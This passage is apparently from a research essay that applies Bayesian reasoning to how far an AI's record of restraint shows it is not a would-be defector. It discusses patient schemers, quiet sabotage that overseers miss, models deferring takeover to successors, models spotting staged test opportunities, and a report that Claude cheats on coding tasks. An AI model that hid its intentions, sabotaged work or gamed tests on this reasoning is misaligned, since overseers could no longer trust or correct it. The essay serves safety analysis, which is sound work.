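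A would-be defector also has to think of the option. If only one in ten would think of it when the opportunity arose, q would fall from 50% to 5%, and observing restraint would lower the chance that the AI is a would-be defector only to 19.2%.

There is a further complication, which is that people don't observe restraint directly. They observe that nobody has noticed an attempt. If people would notice an attempt with probability d, and would otherwise mistake it for ordinary work, the Bayes factor becomes

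1 / (1 − qd)

With q at 90% and d at 50%, the chance that an agent is a would-be defector falls only to 12.1%, compared with 2.4% if people would notice every attempt. This matters most inside an AI laboratory. Quiet sabotage can be worthwhile at much lower odds of takeover than an open attempt, which raises q. But it is worthwhile because people may never recognise it, which lowers d. A good record there could mean either that agents don't sabotage research or that they do so without being noticed.

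### Why a million quiet sessions add so little

We can multiply the results of many sessions only if each session is an independent test. If they were independent and q were 1%, a thousand sessions would give a Bayes factor of about 23,000 and reduce the chance that the AI is a would-be defector from 20% to about one in 93,000, and a million sessions would reduce it to practically zero.

This is a mistake if one model applies one policy, meaning a fixed rule for how to act in each kind of situation. In that case, a q of 1% means that 1% of would-be defectors always act on opportunities this good and the other 99% never do, rather than that each has a 1% chance of acting in each session. Of the 200 would-be defectors in the example, two reveal themselves in the first session. The other 198 would hold back in every session, so the chance stays at 19.8% however long the record gets.

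Such a model's record is therefore only as informative as its best perceived opportunity. If an agent behaves well in a million sessions where it sees a one in 2 million chance of a successful takeover, and in one session where it sees a 20% chance, all the useful evidence comes from that one session.

A long record of restraint can still help indirectly, because an AI's perceived odds may vary for reasons nobody else can see. Suppose one session in 100,000 leads a model to believe, wrongly, that it has a 20% chance of taking over. A million sessions would include about ten of these mistakes, and a model willing to attempt a takeover at odds above 10% would probably have acted on at least one. Variety matters more than volume here, because a million requests to fix web pages are less likely to include such a session than a million requests from hospitals, banks and laboratories.

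### When counting sessions does work

Models generate text partly at random, and small differences in a prompt can change what they do, so their behavior varies between sessions. If that variation is independent from one session to the next, then the more sessions an agent completes without misbehaving, the lower its rate of misbehavior is likely to be.

Let r be the chance of an attempt in each session. The chance of no attempts in n sessions is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives rn ≈ 3, so

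r ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no attempts in n sessions would be less than 5%. A million sessions without an attempt therefore suggest a rate below about three in a million. The earlier limit of one in 18,000 comes from applying the same rule to OpenAI's 54,218 simulated Codex tasks.

The limit applies only to the kinds of opportunity the sessions contained. If just 100 of the million sessions offered a good chance of gaining power, the limit for good chances is 3%, and the other 999,900 sessions do not lower it. Similar sessions also may not be independent. If the million sessions fall into 1,000 kinds of task, and the agent's conduct varies between kinds but not within them, there are effectively only 1,000 observations and the limit is 0.3%.

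Even a very low rate can lead to many attempts if a model is used enough. At three attempts per million sessions, we would expect about 30 in the next 10 million sessions. That may be tolerable for a coding agent whose attempts would nearly all fail, but much less so for agents whose attempts each had a real chance of success.

### What good behavior at poor odds can rule out

Some would-be defectors would make attempts even when their chances were terrible, and a long quiet record is good evidence against those.

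| Would-be defector | What it does at poor odds | Is a quiet record evidence against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Sometimes makes an attempt without weighing its chances | Yes, and more sessions help |
| Gambler on long odds | Makes an attempt because it wants power enormously or has little to lose | Yes, if the odds it saw were above its tiny break-even odds |
| Overconfident | Makes an attempt because its chances look good to it | Yes, if people would notice the failure |
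| Patient | Does its job and waits | No |
| Unaware of the option | Does its job until something gives it the idea | No |

How reassuring the lack of known attempts is depends on which kinds of would-be defector are common. Suppose it rules out the first three kinds completely. If those kinds make up 10% of would-be defectors, the chance that the AI is a would-be defector falls from 20% to 18.4%. If they make up 75%, it falls to 5.9%. The lack of known attempts should therefore be quite reassuring to someone who expects a misaligned model today to be clumsy and overconfident, but hardly reassuring to someone who expects it to be a careful planner.

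Models' overconfidence on coding tasks somewhat supports the first view. Patience may also be hard to justify for a model that its developer will replace within months, unless it expects a better chance before then or cares about what a later model achieves. So restraint is more informative when an AI expects to be replaced, if it minds being replaced.

### Would bad intentions show in small harms first?

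A patient AI is most dangerous if it gives no warning. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment, thinks we would probably get some warning. He argues that takeover would probably require several abilities, such as hacking, which models will acquire at different times. It would also require inclinations, such as a willingness to act covertly and to resist changes to one's goals. If developers fail to remove these inclinations, he expects them to grow with each generation of models and to cause real harm well before any model could kill everyone.

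Barak objects in particular to the idea that an AI's values would make every rogue option unattractive except takeover itself. For there to be no signal, acting would need to have a lower expected value than holding back at every stage except the last. A model would also have to care about what its successors achieve and leave the attempt to one of them, perhaps several generations later. Each generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in other work.

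He claims that people would have many chances to learn, but he doesn't conclude that they will be safe. He thinks they could waste those chances, explaining away each of a series of growing failures, and still end in catastrophe.

The opposing view is that the decisive test comes only when takeover is possible. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish the time before an AI can overpower humanity from the time after, when it must never try because it would succeed. They compare this to launching a rocket, since engineers can learn a great deal on the ground but can adjust much less after liftoff. Supporters of this view accept that people can learn useful lessons from smaller failures. But they doubt that lessons about preventing jailbreaks, for example, will carry over to preventing a takeover, because takeover becomes a much better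 strategy for the AI once it can work.

They also think that a very capable AI planning a takeover wouldn't reveal its plans early, because that would be an obvious mistake. They fear such an AI more than they fear present models, which do make obvious mistakes.

One critic of Barak distinguishes two levels of ability. Above level X, an AI that wants power can reliably hide this. Above a much higher level, Y, AIs can take over. Researchers can then catch and study only the AIs below X, while their methods have to work up to Y. The AIs just below X would most resemble the dangerous ones, but would also be hard to catch. If a new training method seemed to stop the scheming, researchers might not know whether it had removed the motive or had just made the AI slightly better at hiding it.

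The disagreement is largely about whether misaligned models would be loyal to one another. Suppose four generations of models are all would-be defectors, with better opportunities each time, so that q is 1%, 5%, 20% and then 50%. If each generation has unrelated goals, the chance that all four hold back is about 38%. If four companies each had such a series, the chance that none of the 16 models made an attempt would be only about 2%. But if every model would be just as happy for a later one to take over, the early ones have good reason to wait. In that case, q could stay near zero until the last generation, and there would almost certainly be no attempts before then.

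Barak's argument is therefore convincing for models whose goals vary and whose concealment is imperfect, which seems true of present ones. It weakens as models get better at concealment or start to treat their successors as allies. His critics suggest that researchers could create schemers whose goals conflict with those of other models, since such schemers would have more reason to take risks or accept a deal.

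The break-ins of 2026 fit his expectation in one respect, since recklessness about finishing tasks did appear in limited harms first. But they don't show that an interest in takeover would appear the same way, because an agent with that interest could have a reason to hide it until it is more powerful, and a merely reckless agent has no such reason.

Developers may also learn the wrong lesson from early signals. Critics worry about a cycle in which a company notices a bad behavior, reduces it without removing its cause, and then builds a more capable model in which the remaining cases are harder to detect. The falling rate of misbehavior would look like progress. In a later essay on giving AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith distinguishes between training a model against a method of detecting scheming and using the method only to check the results of other training. Both can favor models that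 hide their scheming, but he expects the first to do so much faster. In the calculation, training a model until it passes a particular test lowers q for that test, so passing it is weaker evidence.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Carlsmith calls the basic difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He defines a dangerous input as a situation in which the AI has a real option of going rogue successfully. Developers need the AI to reject that option, but they can train and test it only on safe inputs, where it has no such option. If the AI fails on a dangerous input, they may not get another try.

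A lack of good past opportunities to do harm isn't always a serious obstacle to trust. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, though Bob has never had one, because he knows Bob's character and a lot about how people behave in general. Carlsmith also notes that engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. A good enough understanding of what drives an AI could justify trusting it too, even if all of its past opportunities were poor. But people understand AI systems much less well than they understand their friends, and a misaligned AI may be trying to mislead them.

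Carlsmith gives an example of how developers might test an AI safely. An AI could do most of its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, but its developers train it not to press the button. They want to know whether it will still leave the button alone when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can keep fans of three other teams out of training, introduce them later and see whether the AI presses the button. If it leaves the button alone each time, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

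This works because one set of fans is much like another. Carlsmith admits that a real chance to take power may differ from every safe situation in important ways. For example, people who behave well in a minor office can become corrupt in a powerful one, and a safe imitation of power might not reproduce that effect. His example also assumes that the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. A patient AI would treat the fans of all four teams alike, because none of them would give it a chance to take over.

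He recommends that developers avoid changing an AI's abilities and its options at the same time. It is easier to predict whether a kind, honest person would steal your money given the chance than whether they would do so just after taking an untested drug that made them far more intelligent. A laboratory that gives a new, more capable model broader access on its first day changes both at once. The old model's restraint is then doubly indirect evidence about the new one, because it comes from a less capable model with narrower access.

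*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, is more hopeful. It argues that an AI trained on tightly limited tasks might keep following instructions even if it could do whatever it wanted. Models trained to follow instructions in narrow areas, such as answering questions in English, have gone on to follow instructions about programming or in other languages. The essay also responds to a common comparison with evolution, which favoured having children but produced people who use birth control. Most people still want children, so what evolution favoured carried over fairly well to a world with new options.

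These examples are encouraging evidence that a model's good behavior carries over when the subject changes in ordinary ways. They are weaker evidence that it carries over when the incentives change, because a model doesn't gain power by ignoring an instruction in French.

The essay's second argument requires less from the first AI. Its author doubts that most people would pass the "god emperor test" of keeping democratic institutions in charge despite having unlimited power. Developers might instead need only an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take an expert a year. They could ask it to build a successor they could trust with two-year projects, and so on. An early AI in this series might be able to take over, but to do so it would have to break its instructions on a task very similar to those in its training.

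If the author is right, an agent's record on research tasks is good evidence of how it will behave on the next one. But two tasks that look alike to a developer can look very different to an AI willing to defect, if one offers a 20% chance of taking over and the other offers none. The argument works for an AI that has simply learned to follow instructions, though it doesn't help us distinguish that AI from one that follows them because it has had nothing to gain by refusing.

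Readers of the essay objected that it assumes the problem is already solved. One pointed out that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks. Software can often catch such cheating, but it is much harder to check whether a piece of safety research will make the next model more obedient or help it avoid oversight. The author accepts that AIs might learn to scheme by default and mainly claims that the outcome could go either way. That is a reasonable answer to someone nearly certain of disaster, but it gives little reason for confidence.

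### The records of earlier models

A company that releases a new model every few months has little experience with the newest one, so it relies partly on the records of earlier models. Anthropic's February report includes "Experience with prior models" under its prior expectations about sabotage, and the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section with the same title under its background expectations. METR (2025) also cited experience with previous models when it judged hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely in Opus 4.

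Anthropic makes this argument in Claim 3.1 of its August report. It assumes that Mythos 5 and Model 2 behave like its earlier, less capable models, because it trained them all in similar ways. It found no severe and pervasive misalignment in the earlier models, and assumes it would have detected any that existed. It concludes that the newer models are unlikely to have it either.

Each assumption limits how much of the evidence carries over. Suppose earlier tests reduced the chance that an old model was a would-be defector from 20% to 2.4%, and there is a 60% chance that the new model has the same motives. If it doesn't, its chance of being a would-be defector is back at 20%. The new model's overall chance is therefore about 9.5%, so the first change of model has undone roughly 40% of the reduction. If the old model never had a good opportunity, the tests lowered its chance only to 19.8%,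 so there was almost no evidence to carry over.

The second assumption relies on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model can't act badly without people noticing, a clean record means it probably hasn't acted badly. But a clean record doesn't show what the model would have done with a better opportunity. An old model that couldn't hide its actions could still have had bad intentions and a good reason not to act on them. To detect such a model, Anthropic would have to find evidence of its intentions in its reasoning or elsewhere.

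Claim 3.1 is more convincing than this might suggest, because a pervasively misaligned model would probably misbehave even when it had no chance of gaining power. Anthropic supports this in Claim 3.2 with experiments in which it trained a model to misbehave. The bad behavior was obvious, so Anthropic expects it would notice the same behavior in a normal model, though it has become less confident about this since the attack on Hugging Face. The experiments are also limited because a model trained to misbehave openly may not resemble one that has a reason to wait.

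If a company such as Anthropic starts with a low suspicion of a new model because its predecessors behaved well, it can't then cite their good behavior as further evidence, because that would count the same records twice. Further evidence has to come from the new model, or from opportunities that the old models never had.

### Better opportunities are more informative and more dangerous

The most informative way to test an AI would be to give it an excellent chance to take over, but this is also the most dangerous way. If there is a 20% chance that the AI is a would-be defector, the chance that the test ends in takeover is 0.2 × q × p, where p is the real chance of success. The table below uses the same invented set of would-be defectors and assumes that the AI judges its chance of success accurately.

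| Real odds of success | q | Chance that the test ends in takeover | Chance of a would-be defector after restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250,000 | 1% | 1 in 125 million | 19.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

At first, the danger of the test rises faster than the information it provides. Going from the first row to the second makes the test 125,000 times more dangerous and lowers the remaining suspicion by less than two percentage points. Nobody would knowingly accept the last row's 10.8% risk of takeover to learn whether an AI is trustworthy. But a company could drift towards that risk by giving its agents a little more access each month and treating every month without trouble as a reason to give them more.

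A convincing fake opportunity would avoid the trade-off. If an AI believed it had a 60% chance of taking over when its real chance was zero, its restraint would reduce the suspicion to 2.4% at no risk of takeover. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the opportunity was a test, its perceived chance of success would fall to 30%, q would fall to 50%, and the remaining suspicion would be 11.1%.

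Carlsmith thinks that fakes like this would solve much of the problem if they worked in general, but he doesn't think developers can count on them, because an AI more intelligent than its testers may see through them. Some opportunities are also hard to fake, such as one that depends on years of technological progress. Researchers might eventually be able to change an AI's beliefs directly, by altering its internal workings, so that they wouldn't need to stage a believable fake situation.

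He adds that safe tests will become scarcer as AIs improve. An AI good enough at persuasion could be dangerous in any long conversation, and one good enough at hacking could be dangerous on most computers. Even an ordinary test could give such an AI a real opportunity.
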